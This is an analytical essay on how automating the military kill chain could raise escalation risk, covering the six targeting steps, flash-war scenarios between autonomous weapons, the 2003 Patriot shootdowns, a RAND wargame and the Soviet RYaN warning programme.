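# Where automation in the military kill chain creates escalation risk

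## The six steps of an attack and two accounts of escalation

A kill chain is the sequence of steps a military follows from discovering a target to judging the effect of its attack. The US armed forces count six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). Since the 1990s they have tried to speed up the sequence, first with better sensors and data links, and more recently with software that sorts images, flags objects and ranks options for a commander.

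Many researchers worry that this speed makes wars harder to contain, but they differ on which steps create the danger. The best-known fear is about the engage step, where weapons could fire without a person's approval. Other researchers argue that speed in the earlier steps can widen a war even when a person authorizes every strike.

### From slogan to procedure

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, told a symposium that by about 2025 his service would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on land or at sea. The phrase became an unofficial slogan in the service, and officers later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

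The slogan appealed largely because of a recent failure in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from trucks and drove away before American pilots could find them. The same pilots easily destroyed fixed targets, according to *Compressing the Kill Chain* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003). Lieutenant Colonel Gregory Marzolf, in a study of Air Force targeting, traced the service's awareness of the problem to that war and to NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. The process was faster by 1999, when staff could redirect a U-2 spy plane in flight, send its pictures to analysts in California, pass the result to an operations centre in Italy and direct a waiting aircraft to the target, sometimes in as little as 12 minutes. General John Jumper, who ran the Air Force's combat command in 2000, wanted "single-digit minutes" between the order to look and the bombs landing.

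The slogan has since become doctrine. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, which planners do three or four days ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up after the day's orders have gone out. F2T2EA describes dynamic targeting. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual that all the US services share, planned targets go through the same steps, but the staff mostly confirm decisions they have already made.

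### One launcher, six steps

The target in this example is a truck that carries a short-range ballistic missile and has just left its shed. The target and all the times that follow are invented.

In the *find* step, analysts look for anything that might be worth attacking. A commander has already told them which kinds of object matter most, and a collection plan directs drones, satellites and radar aircraft to the most likely places. When a detection looks promising, the staff can pursue it at once, pass it to the slower planning process, keep watching, or discard it. A detection that goes forward is nominated as a potential target for a closer look. In the example, an analyst going through drone footage by eye notices the truck 30 minutes after it left the shed.

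At *fix*, operators determine whether the object is really a launcher and exactly where it is. They turn more sensors on it and compare its shape, radio emissions and other physical signs with what they know of enemy equipment. They also estimate how long the target will stay exposed. They then pass the positive identification and precise coordinates to the next step. An Italian comment on NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, puts positive identification at the same point, in a longer version of the sequence that adds a step called "exploit". Ruling out a fuel tanker and pinning down the truck's position takes 12 minutes.

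In the *track* step, sensor operators keep the truck in view, hand it from one drone to another and update their estimate of how long it will stay exposed. If they lose it, they return to the *fix* step, and perhaps to *find*. Tracking continues alongside the later steps until the strike is over, so only the first handover, which takes four minutes, adds to the total time.

The fourth step, *target*, includes the decision whether to attack. The staff check the truck against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) and a list of things that nobody may strike. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and clear the airspace. Then an authorized officer approves or refuses the attack. The Air Force warns that this step can take the longest. Who can approve a strike depends on the target. A commander may delegate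 the authority to the level with the best information, but a strike likely to harm many civilians may have to go up to the secretary of defense or the president. In this example, the staff work takes seven minutes and the approval eight, because the officer wants to know whether anyone lives in a farmhouse beside the road.

At *engage*, a controller sends the order to a crew, who confirm that the target is hostile and fire. This takes six minutes, nearly all of it flight time. At *assess*, analysts judge whether the strike worked. Drone video shows the truck burning, and five minutes later they report a hit. A first look like this leaves much uncertain, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that staffs do not generally recommend a second attack based on it, though a commander may order one after a confirmed miss. After the Kosovo war, NATO had to send experts to the sites to tell destroyed Serb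 vehicles from decoys.

Suppose software scans the drone footage, matches the truck against a library of images, tracks it from sensor to sensor and drafts the attack options. The officer's decision, the flight and the damage check still take as long as before.

| Step | By hand (minutes) | With software (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 30 | 2 |
| Fix | 12 | 1 |
| Track (handover) | 4 | 1 |
| Target: staff work | 7 | 2 |
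| Target: human approval | 8 | 8 |
| Engage | 6 | 6 |
| Assess | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 25 |

The officer still takes eight minutes, but that is now 32 per cent of the total, up from 11 per cent, and the largest single share. In general, if approval takes *A* minutes and everything else takes *R*, approval's share is *A*/(*A* + *R*), which approaches 100 per cent as *R* shrinks.

This creates pressure on the officer. Say the crew will drive the truck into a tunnel 18 minutes after leaving the shed. Done by hand, the attack lands at minute 67, so there is no point in hurrying anyone. With software it lands at minute 20, two minutes late, and the approval is the easiest step to shorten. If the officer takes five minutes instead of eight, the attack will hit the truck, but the officer may not get an answer about the farmhouse.

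Figures from training and combat fit this pattern, though distance also matters. Major General Daniel Leaf, who oversaw Air Force requirements in 2003, described two training flights to Air & Space Forces Magazine. British Harrier pilots took about 10 minutes to locate a target from spoken directions, while American F-16 pilots with a simple data link found and attacked theirs in less than one. Approval had not sped up to match. In the Kosovo war, more than a dozen countries had a vote on possible targets, and approving one took 14 days on average. Leaf proposed settling as much as possible beforehand, through cleared target lists and rules of engagement that already specify when a pilot should fire. But he said that if an aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain. Approval is the main delay only when a weapon is already close by, which was one reason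 Jumper had pressed to arm the Predator drone.

Settling things beforehand has a drawback. Air Force doctrine states that a compressed decision cycle brings more risk because there is less time for detailed coordination.

### Where the person stands

The most drastic way to shorten approval is to change what the person does. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, defines the usual terms. With a human in the loop, no strike happens until an operator approves it, either after studying the target or by choosing from a list. With a human on the loop, the machine detects targets and fires unless a supervisor stops it, and the supervisor may have little time to do so. With the human off the loop, nobody supervises, and the system is an autonomous weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Moving the launcher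 strike from "in" to "on" might leave the officer 30 seconds to object instead of eight minutes to approve.

Bode, a professor of international relations, thinks this vocabulary directs attention to the wrong end of the process. A person at the end of the chain may be "ornamental", in her word, if earlier stages have already determined what that person sees. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, likewise deals with weapons and does not cover most of the earlier stages.

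Most of the software in the earlier steps is decision support, which sorts data, flags targets or ranks options for a person who makes the decision. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out that such systems date back to the 1970s, and they count target nomination (proposing a specific object or person for attack) as decision support, separate from autonomous weapons. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer sort decision support into three kinds by function. Descriptive systems organize and present data, predictive systems look for patterns in order to anticipate events, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action.

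Air Force generals wanted all three kinds of support long before today's machine learning. General Michael Ryan, the chief of staff in 2000, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he hoped for descriptive support from algorithms that would merge satellite pictures, intercepted signals and drone video so that "things just leap out at you". Officials at the combat command were preparing predictive tools to help analysts anticipate where missile launchers would appear. Jumper imagined a program that would work out the best mix of aircraft and weapons and then prompt the planner with "Do you want to do this or not?"

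Descriptive, predictive and prescriptive systems carry different risks. Chernavskikh and Palayer think the layout and wording of a descriptive display can lead a commander towards an escalatory conclusion, even though the display recommends nothing. They expect prediction to work well for outcomes governed by physics, such as a missile's point of impact, and badly for an enemy's intentions. With prescriptive systems, the problem is often that the officer sees the recommendation but not what context the software left out. All three also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

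### Attribution comes first

None of the six steps involves determining who carried out an earlier attack. Air Force doctrine comes closest with combat identification, which has three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends, judged for instance by its course relative to friendly forces. These levels apply to an object that someone can see now, while attribution concerns a past event, for which the evidence may be some wreckage, a radar trace and a few intercepted calls. Intelligence services and political leaders usually weigh this evidence.

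Yet the sequence often starts with attribution, because the find step begins with a commander's guidance, which depends on whom the government believes it is fighting. Suppose a rocket kills a dozen soldiers in their barracks. Ministers conclude that the neighbouring country's army fired it and order the air force to hunt down that army's launchers. If a militia fired the rocket, the air force can carry out all six steps without a mistake and still bomb the wrong country.

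The boundary is not always clear. The Air Force describes running the process partly in reverse in Iraq and Afghanistan, where analysts used recorded sensor data to trace a target back to the camp it came from. This can show where an attack started, but it does not by itself show who ordered it.

### Kinds of escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Dropping more of the same bombs on the same kinds of target may not qualify. After Germany introduced gas in the First World War, neither side saw the Allies' use of it in reply as much of a further escalation. Analysts call a rise in intensity vertical escalation, and a spread to new places, targets or parties horizontal escalation.

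Chernavskikh and Palayer follow the usual division of escalation by intent. Escalation is deliberate when a government destroys the launcher to raise the stakes. It is inadvertent when the government means to strike an ordinary conventional weapon and does not foresee that the other side will treat the strike as crossing a line. This is a real risk with weapons such as Russia's Iskander, which can fire either conventional or nuclear missiles, because the owner may take the loss of a launcher as the beginning of an attack on its nuclear forces. Escalation is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorized action, for example if the supposed launcher was a crane or a crew fired without orders.

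Retaliation against the wrong country does not fit neatly as either deliberate or accidental escalation. The leaders who order it intend to strike, and may well intend to escalate, but they act on a factual mistake. Which label to use seems less important than the fact that the mistake occurred before anyone began to look for a target.

### The two accounts

The flash-war account concerns the engage step. Two rival forces deploy autonomous weapons near each other. One system detects an approaching drone, classifies it as an attack and fires. The other side's system detects the shot and fires back, which triggers the first system again, and each round takes seconds. This can happen even when both systems work as their designers intended. By the time a commander on either side understands what is happening, both sides have taken losses that their governments feel bound to answer. On this account,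 the danger comes from removing people from the decision to fire, and the natural safeguard is to put a person back in that decision.

The upstream account starts with that person already in place. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that decision support raises the risk of nuclear escalation less by removing people than by undermining the conditions under which they can exercise judgment. An officer or a president gets a faster warning, a picture that looks more certain and less time, and may overreact to something that a slower process would have cleared up. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes a related point about military AI in general, calling it a myth that the main risk lies in ever greater autonomy. The enemy's fears can also lead to escalation, even if neither side has autonomous weapons. If one side gets much better at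 finding and tracking mobile missiles and submarines, the other may doubt its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, and may feel pressure to use those weapons before it loses them.

To tell these accounts apart in an actual incident, it helps to ask which steps machines carried out, who authorized the use of force, what difference speed made, and whether the same thing would have happened anyway.

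Any answer about machines has to specify the type of system because, as Wood and colleagues argue, a criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another. Software that identifies a truck in drone footage and software that fires an interceptor are dangerous in different ways, if they are dangerous at all. Assessing authorization requires knowing who approved the order, what that person saw, how long they had and whether they could realistically have refused.

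Speed matters when someone would have used the lost minutes, for example to wait for a second sensor or phone the other government. If the launcher had been unable to move all day, a 25-minute kill chain would only have destroyed it sooner.

The counterfactual is the hardest of the four. RAND's list of American wars that escalated in ways their initiators did not anticipate begins with the Revolutionary War, and the crisis of July 1914 became a world war without computers. The fact that a war widened while automated systems were in use therefore does little to show that they caused it. Better evidence would be a similar incident in which people worked without the software and chose differently, or a record showing that the decision-makers had made up their minds before the software produced any output.

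## Engage: autonomous weapons that react to each other

A flash war needs autonomous weapons on both sides. If only one side has them, a weapon that fires at the wrong thing causes an accident, and people on the other side decide how to respond.

Some weapons can already fire without human approval. In its "auto-special" mode, the Aegis system on US warships launches missiles at anything it has identified as a hostile aircraft or missile unless an operator aborts the launch. The Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area and attacks any enemy radars it finds. Klare (2018) gives both examples in his review of Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. Neither weapon has set off anything like a flash war, partly because Aegis is built largely to stop missiles, which do not shoot back.

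### From a false signal to a firefight

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two governments think war could break out. Each has deployed a swarm, a large group of drones that coordinate among themselves, close to the other's. At that distance, the control software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack. It can order the drones to evade or shoot, and they may be lost if it waits.

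A sensor in one of two opposing swarms registers a glint of sunlight, and the software classifies it as a rocket's flame. An unexpected manoeuvre by the other swarm or a malfunction would have the same effect. The first swarm fires, and the second detects the gunfire and fires back. The original mistake no longer matters, because each side now has real evidence of an attack.

Engineers would normally look for such failures in testing, but Altmann and Sauer think they cannot do so here, because nobody can rehearse the meeting of two hostile swarms or foresee all its possible outcomes. A military can test its drones only against a guess at the enemy's software, which the enemy keeps secret. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that a commander may not know when his own weapons would fire first. His example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game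 Go. When its developers released games it had played against itself, experts described the strategies as "from an alternate dimension". A weapon trained in a similar way might learn that shooting first gives it an advantage. Making the weapon fully predictable would remove that risk, but would also make it easier for an adaptive enemy weapon to defeat. Leys doubts that experience will solve the problem, since each side will keep replacing its software and the lessons of one encounter may not apply to the next.

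GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which summarizes a talk on the political scientist's 2019 article "When Speed Kills", identifies two features of autonomous weapons that matter for stability. They may operate faster, and people may have less control over what they do. The flash-war argument depends on both. No one can control a naval mine once a ship has laid it, but it does not respond to the enemy's moves, so minefields do not raise fears of a flash war. A very fast missile that needs human approval can take part in an exchange only as fast as a person can approve it.

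Fighting that started this way might also be hard to stop. Governments at war often signal by doing less, for instance by halting air raids for a day to find out whether the other side wants to talk. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird points out that a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat such a lull as an opening to attack harder, or mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. Klare quotes Scharre as saying that autonomous weapons would have "no ability to step back from the brink of war".

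In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre gave a further reason to prefer human soldiers in a crisis. A government can tell its troops that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. The order is vague, but soldiers understand its purpose and can apply it to situations that nobody listed. Scharre is unsure whether software would understand the consequences of its actions in the same way.

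Laird also describes a risk that arises before the first shot. A government that faces autonomous weapons may fear a sudden and decisive attack, and strike first so as not to fight from a weakened position. Altmann and Sauer reach a similar conclusion about swarms, which are cheap, spare the attacker's soldiers and are hard to defend against, so the side that moves first gains a lot. This danger is real, but it differs from a flash war because people would decide to attack, perhaps after days of discussion, and could do so with ordinary bombers.

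### The crash of 6 May 2010

Altmann and Sauer, Leys, and Scharre all compare a flash war to trading programs reacting to each other. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

The two US market regulators published a joint inquiry that September. They traced the crash to a very large order to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a time when traders were already nervous. These contracts are bets on the future level of a share index. The seller's program set its pace by the volume of recent trading and ignored price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly began trading them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. No one had planned a crash, and each program was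 following its instructions.

An automatic safeguard on the Chicago futures exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the contract's price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares were still trading at absurd prices, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of minutes earlier.

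The comparison is useful for understanding how the trouble starts but not how it ends, because an exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it and can stop them all at once. Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority exists between states, and Scharre makes the same point about war, in which nobody can call a timeout. The Chicago pause also worked because it was automatic. A supervisor would have needed far longer to notice the fall, work out the cause and order a halt than the few seconds when the price was falling fastest.

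Cancelling trades has no military equivalent either. A broker who lost money on a cancelled trade gets it back, but a navy cannot get back a sunk ship or its crew. Even if both governments agreed within the hour that the exchange of fire had been a mistake, each would still have to explain the deaths to its public.

Altmann and Sauer note that small market crashes and interventions happen every day, so regulators can see how trading programs interact and adjust the safeguards. Rival militaries rarely see their systems interact, and when they do, it is likely to be during a crisis.

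Researchers have proposed some partial substitutes for a circuit breaker. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, as a forum where militaries would share information about the systems they deploy. Breaking Defense reported on a tabletop game about uncrewed craft operating near Chinese ones, run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution. Participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China refuses to, or agrees and then ignores them. Both ideas could make a first mistake less likely and easier to explain afterwards, but neither would stop an exchange already running at machine speed.

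### How fast the fighting would grow

How much an exchange escalates before anyone can stop it depends on how strongly and quickly each side replies and how long outsiders need to step in. A small model illustrates how these factors combine. Its numbers are invented, so its results are not estimates, and none of the works cited above uses it.

Suppose each side answers an attack with one *g* times as large. If one side fires 10 missiles and *g* is 1.2, the other fires 12, the first then fires about 14, and so on. Call one reply from each side an exchange. An exchange multiplies the size of the attacks by *g* × *g*, which is 1.44 in this case. If an exchange takes time *t*, and outsiders need time *T* to intervene, there is room for *T*/*t* exchanges before they succeed. The attacks therefore grow by a factor of

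(*g* × *g*)^(*T*/*t*)

| Who replies | *g* | One exchange (*t*) | Time to intervene (*T*) | Exchanges | Size of attacks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1.2 | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 12 | about 80 times the first |
| People | 1.2 | 24 hours | 4 days | 4 | 4.3 times |
| People, working faster | 1.2 | 12 hours | 4 days | 8 | 18.5 times |
| Machines | 0.9 | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 12 | 8 per cent of the first |
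| People | 0.9 | 24 hours | 4 days | 4 | 43 per cent |

With *g* at 1.2, the machines do far more damage in two minutes than the people do in four days, because outsiders are slow relative to the fighting between machines. Outsiders have time to intervene only once in either case, but they do so after twelve exchanges between machines, compared with four between people. If they could step in after 20 seconds, the machines' attacks would only double. Automatic pauses are so valuable in markets for the same reason.

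The third row involves no autonomous weapons. People still authorize every strike, but they take half as long, perhaps because software finds targets and drafts options for them. Attacks grow 18.5-fold instead of 4.3-fold. Speeding up the earlier steps of the kill chain can therefore have the same kind of effect as speeding up the engage step, as long as diplomats don't also speed up.

When *g* is below 1, each side answers with less than it received, so the fighting dies down, and faster weapons end it sooner. At 0.9, the attacks halve in size about every 3.3 exchanges, which takes the machines 33 seconds and the people more than three days. We therefore learn little from the weapons' speed unless we also know how strongly each side is set to reply, which depends on rules that commanders and programmers choose in advance.

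The two sides need not have the same *g*. The exchange grows if their two values multiplied together exceed 1, so restraint on one side may not be enough to prevent it. Altmann and Sauer mention a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011 because two sellers' programs were setting prices in response to each other. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed the listing, worked out the rule behind each price. One seller always charged 0.998 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.27 times the first seller's. Together, these rules raised the price by about 27 per cent a round, even though the first seller always undercut the second.

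The model leaves out a lot. Its weakest assumption is that *g* stays constant. In a real conflict, the first deaths could push it up sharply, and a frightened government could push it down. The model also puts no limit on how much the attacks can grow. If the outsiders took four minutes instead of two, the machines' attacks would grow more than 6,000-fold, which no arsenal could sustain.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

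The best evidence for the flash-war argument comes from a set of accidents and a game. The accidents happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

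In both cases the Patriot software misclassified the aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the plane's flight path matched the criteria for one. The system also received no reply to its "friend or foe" signal. The soldiers believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In the other case, the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

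The training made things worse. Leys writes that Patriot operators learned to trust the software when threats move too fast for human reactions. The British board reached a similar conclusion, and judged that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A slower decision to fire would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, although the same delay against a real missile might have killed the crew.

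The Patriot shootdowns are good evidence for the first half of the flash-war argument, because a machine misread a signal and the response came too quickly for anyone to correct the mistake. They also show that formal human control may not help much, since soldiers operated the battery that shot down the Tornado and could have refused to fire.

The accidents provide no evidence for the second half because nothing fired back, so *g* in the model was zero. The Tornado had no software to automatically attack whatever shot at it, and its pilots died without knowing who had fired. The British and American commanders were allies who shared a headquarters and had good reason to accept that the shootdown was a mistake.

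On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. This time the pilot responded, mistaking the radar for an enemy's and damaging it with a missile. These were two steps of the sequence Altmann and Sauer describe, though a person took the second. The exchange ended there because the battery did not fire back and both sides soon learned who the other was. Two hostile forces would have had more trouble establishing this, and neither would have been inclined to believe the other.

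### RAND's wargame

Researchers have had to invent examples of escalation between enemies that both have autonomous weapons. The best-known attempt is RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its lead author, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China is the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all four have artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know, "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?"

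The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves in December 2020. China begins by declaring that it will impose its will on the region. The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", the AI system that supports China's central command. The attack has little effect because the carrier is not very modern and depends little on the system.

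The United States and Japan then hold a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watches the exercise and responds elsewhere, blockading Japan with one destroyer outside one port. China's AI chose this move, and the American side does not understand its purpose. The blockade fails, and China turns to unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and drones to help keep Japanese civilian ships in port. It sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

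Japan and the United States send out forces to hunt the submarines, and China shoots down some of their uncrewed aircraft. They decide that China has gone too far and sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answers with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the islands, causing some casualties. The fleets withdraw out of range, and China declares victory. The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

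RAND's researchers concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways the humans did not expect and could not manage. The sequence of moves does not look like a flash war, though, because the account includes no series of exchanges between machines that commanders were unable to stop. The biggest escalations (submarine warfare, the sinking of a crewed submarine and the missile attack) look like decisions the players made after seeing the earlier moves.

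The machines contributed in less dramatic ways. China's AI made a move that its opponents could not interpret, so they missed whatever the blockade was meant to signal. Uncrewed ships and aircraft were also tempting targets. The Chinese side could sink a cargo ship without killing anyone, and may have thought the risk low, but the attack brought out submarine hunters, and the submarine they found had a crew. Wong said her team had speculated before the game that robots might destroy only each other and nobody would much care. Instead, the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and changed how the rest of the game went.

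In the game, the United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people and put machines in harm's way. RAND considers this the safer arrangement, because people can stop a bad move and the loss of a machine gives less reason to retaliate. China gave many decisions to AI, while at least its submarine carried a crew. However, the safer arrangement also left the United States and Japan reacting to China, which decided when to escalate. A government that cared more about winning than about keeping the peace might therefore not choose it.

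The game is limited evidence. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended further games. In a tabletop game, people decide what the machines would have done, so the results partly reflect what the players and organizers expect of autonomous weapons. According to the Sasakawa account, outcomes also depend on who takes part. Most importantly, there was no comparison game with the same scenario but without autonomous systems. Players in such a game might also have ended up with a blockade, a sunk submarine and a missile attack.

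### Too few weapons, and too little ammunition

An obvious objection is that these weapons hardly exist. Air defences that can fire automatically have existed since at least the 1980s, but Scharre says that militaries have not used the automatic modes widely in combat. He says that people remotely control most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine, and that the drones do not really cooperate with each other. He expects warfare at a pace beyond human control to take several decades to arrive, if it does. CNAS, where he works, has also warned of this prospect, which it says Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". It says that people could lose control over escalation as a result (CNAS 2021).

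Altmann and Sauer accept that a flash war also requires both sides to have autonomous weapons. Leys thinks highly capable autonomous weapons will be too complex for most countries, so for some time only the most advanced militaries will have them. That leaves few pairs of countries that could have a flash war, but the most likely pair is the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

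Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that someone could already convert a remotely controlled combat drone to fire at whatever matched a simple pattern, and that the autonomy in such weapons is mostly software, which is easy to copy or steal. Jamming is a strong reason to make drones autonomous. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend the island because they would have to operate where communication is impossible. China's drones would have the same problem. If both sides responded with autonomy, the two swarms Altmann and Sauer describe would face each other in the Taiwan Strait.

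Competition also pushes militaries to delegate lethal authority to machines. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would do so only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyberattacks and electronic warfare. He added that it might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate. Scharre recalls Work asking how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

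Even with the weapons in place, missile stocks and travel time limit how far and how fast an exchange can escalate. Suppose that in the model each side has 90 missiles, about as many as a US destroyer has launch cells, and the first attack uses 10. After four exchanges, or 40 seconds, the side that replied has none left and the other has 15. The growth stops at about four-fold, well short of 80-fold. Missiles that travel a kilometre per second also take 100 seconds to cross between two ships 100 kilometres apart. If the ship under attack waits until it is hit before replying, an exchange takes at least 200 seconds, so an outsider who needs two minutes can intervene while the first reply is still in the air.

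These limits make the most extreme versions of a flash war implausible, but a smaller one could still do serious harm. In the example, the two ships fire 165 missiles at each other in 40 seconds, which would be the worst naval battle in decades. Travel time also protects less if the software fires back when it detects a launch instead of waiting for a hit, as it does when it mistakes sunlight for a rocket flame. Swarms close to each other have almost no distance to cover. Cyber and electronic attacks need neither missiles nor travel time. According to the Sasakawa account, defenders against them will inevitably have to let machines respond on their own, and such exchanges can lead to serious escalation, depending on the form they take.

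The first exchange may not have to be large to cause escalation. If a firefight between drones lasts 40 seconds and kills 50 sailors, both governments must then decide whether to go to war. They would make that decision at ordinary human speed, but with far less room to back down than they had a minute earlier. This seems to be the most plausible form of the flash-war argument, and it is more modest than the claim that machines would fight a whole war by themselves.

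### Would leaders give up control?

Horowitz raises a different objection, that many arguments about AI and nuclear danger assume states act against their own interests. In particular, they assume that leaders will give up control over escalation, when most leaders try hard to avoid tying their hands. Militaries also want systems that work, and a weapon that might start a war by accident does not work. They test their equipment, and the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption by the US armed forces. As an example of this caution, he cites the general in charge of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers, who said in 2016 that he very much liked having a man in the loop on a new bomber. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, makes a related point about China. Its military's theory of victory depends on controlling escalation, which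 gives it good reason not to leave decisions about escalation to software.

This argument is strong for nuclear weapons, the main subject of Horowitz's article, but weaker for the weapons at issue in a flash war. No president has to approve the settings on a patrol drone or a ship's guns. The captain of a ship that may face missiles sensibly switches its defences to automatic because a person would be too slow, and the captain on the other side does the same. Each keeps control over a small part of the situation, but neither controls how the two systems react to each other.

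RAND's players also deliberately gave up some control, changing the autonomous settings on their systems during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. A ship that will fire automatically makes a more credible threat than one whose captain might hesitate, so leaders who usually want to keep control can have a reason to give it up. This had no immediate bad consequences for the players in the Senkaku exercise, where China simply watched. But the threat works only because the ship might really fire, and sunlight on the water could make it fire by mistake.

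Horowitz does not think that caution will always win. He expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, when hype exceeds performance, and sometimes too little later, when it has improved. He also thinks that leaders who fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision may turn to riskier arrangements, such as pre-delegation, in which lower commanders are authorized in advance to fire without a fresh order. He writes that there is not yet enough evidence to say how AI will affect stability between nuclear powers, and that one can argue logically for either side.

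If leaders do keep the decision to fire, there can be no flash war in the strict sense, but there could still be a very fast war. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers writing in a National Defense University journal, open their article with a fictional war in which American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. They call it a flash war. No one in the story is completely sure what caused it, but historians are confident that neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons.

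## Find: the Soviet computer warning programme of the early 1980s

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, ran a programme called RYaN to detect a Western nuclear attack before it began. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and some documents use VRYaN, with a V for "surprise". Officers abroad collected signs of war preparations, and a computer model in Moscow scored Soviet strength relative to that of the United States. RYaN looked for signs of an attack, while the find step usually looks for targets, but its analysts also had to pick out the few things worth acting on from a mass of data. The programme controlled no weapons and people made every decision, so if it made war more likely, it did so in the way the upstream account describes.

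The fullest public description of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The review was secret until 2015, when the US government declassified most of it. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, so it saw Soviet thinking largely from outside.

### Eight minutes or a week

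Soviet leaders had good reason to want earlier warning. The board estimated that before the early 1980s, Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States. New radars and satellites raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983. Late that year NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviets calculated would cut Moscow's warning to about eight minutes. They were probably wrong, because the missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. Warsaw Pact sources put the range at 2,500 kilometres.

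Probably no more than three people could authorize a Soviet nuclear launch, and if time was very short the decision might fall to the general secretary alone. In the autumn of 1983 the general secretary was Yuri Andropov, who was seriously ill with kidney disease.

The KGB hoped to detect NATO's decision to attack before any missiles were launched. In its February 1983 instructions to officers, it assumed that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. If the KGB noticed that decision, Soviet leaders would have a week to check the evidence or telephone Washington. Faster detection would then have slowed a crisis and probably made it safer. But the earliest signs of an attack are also the most ambiguous.

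### A score out of 100

The KGB developed the model in the 1970s, and The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the programme to 1979. According to the board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the two countries without such a tool. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements, based on the factors Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool and currency reserves.

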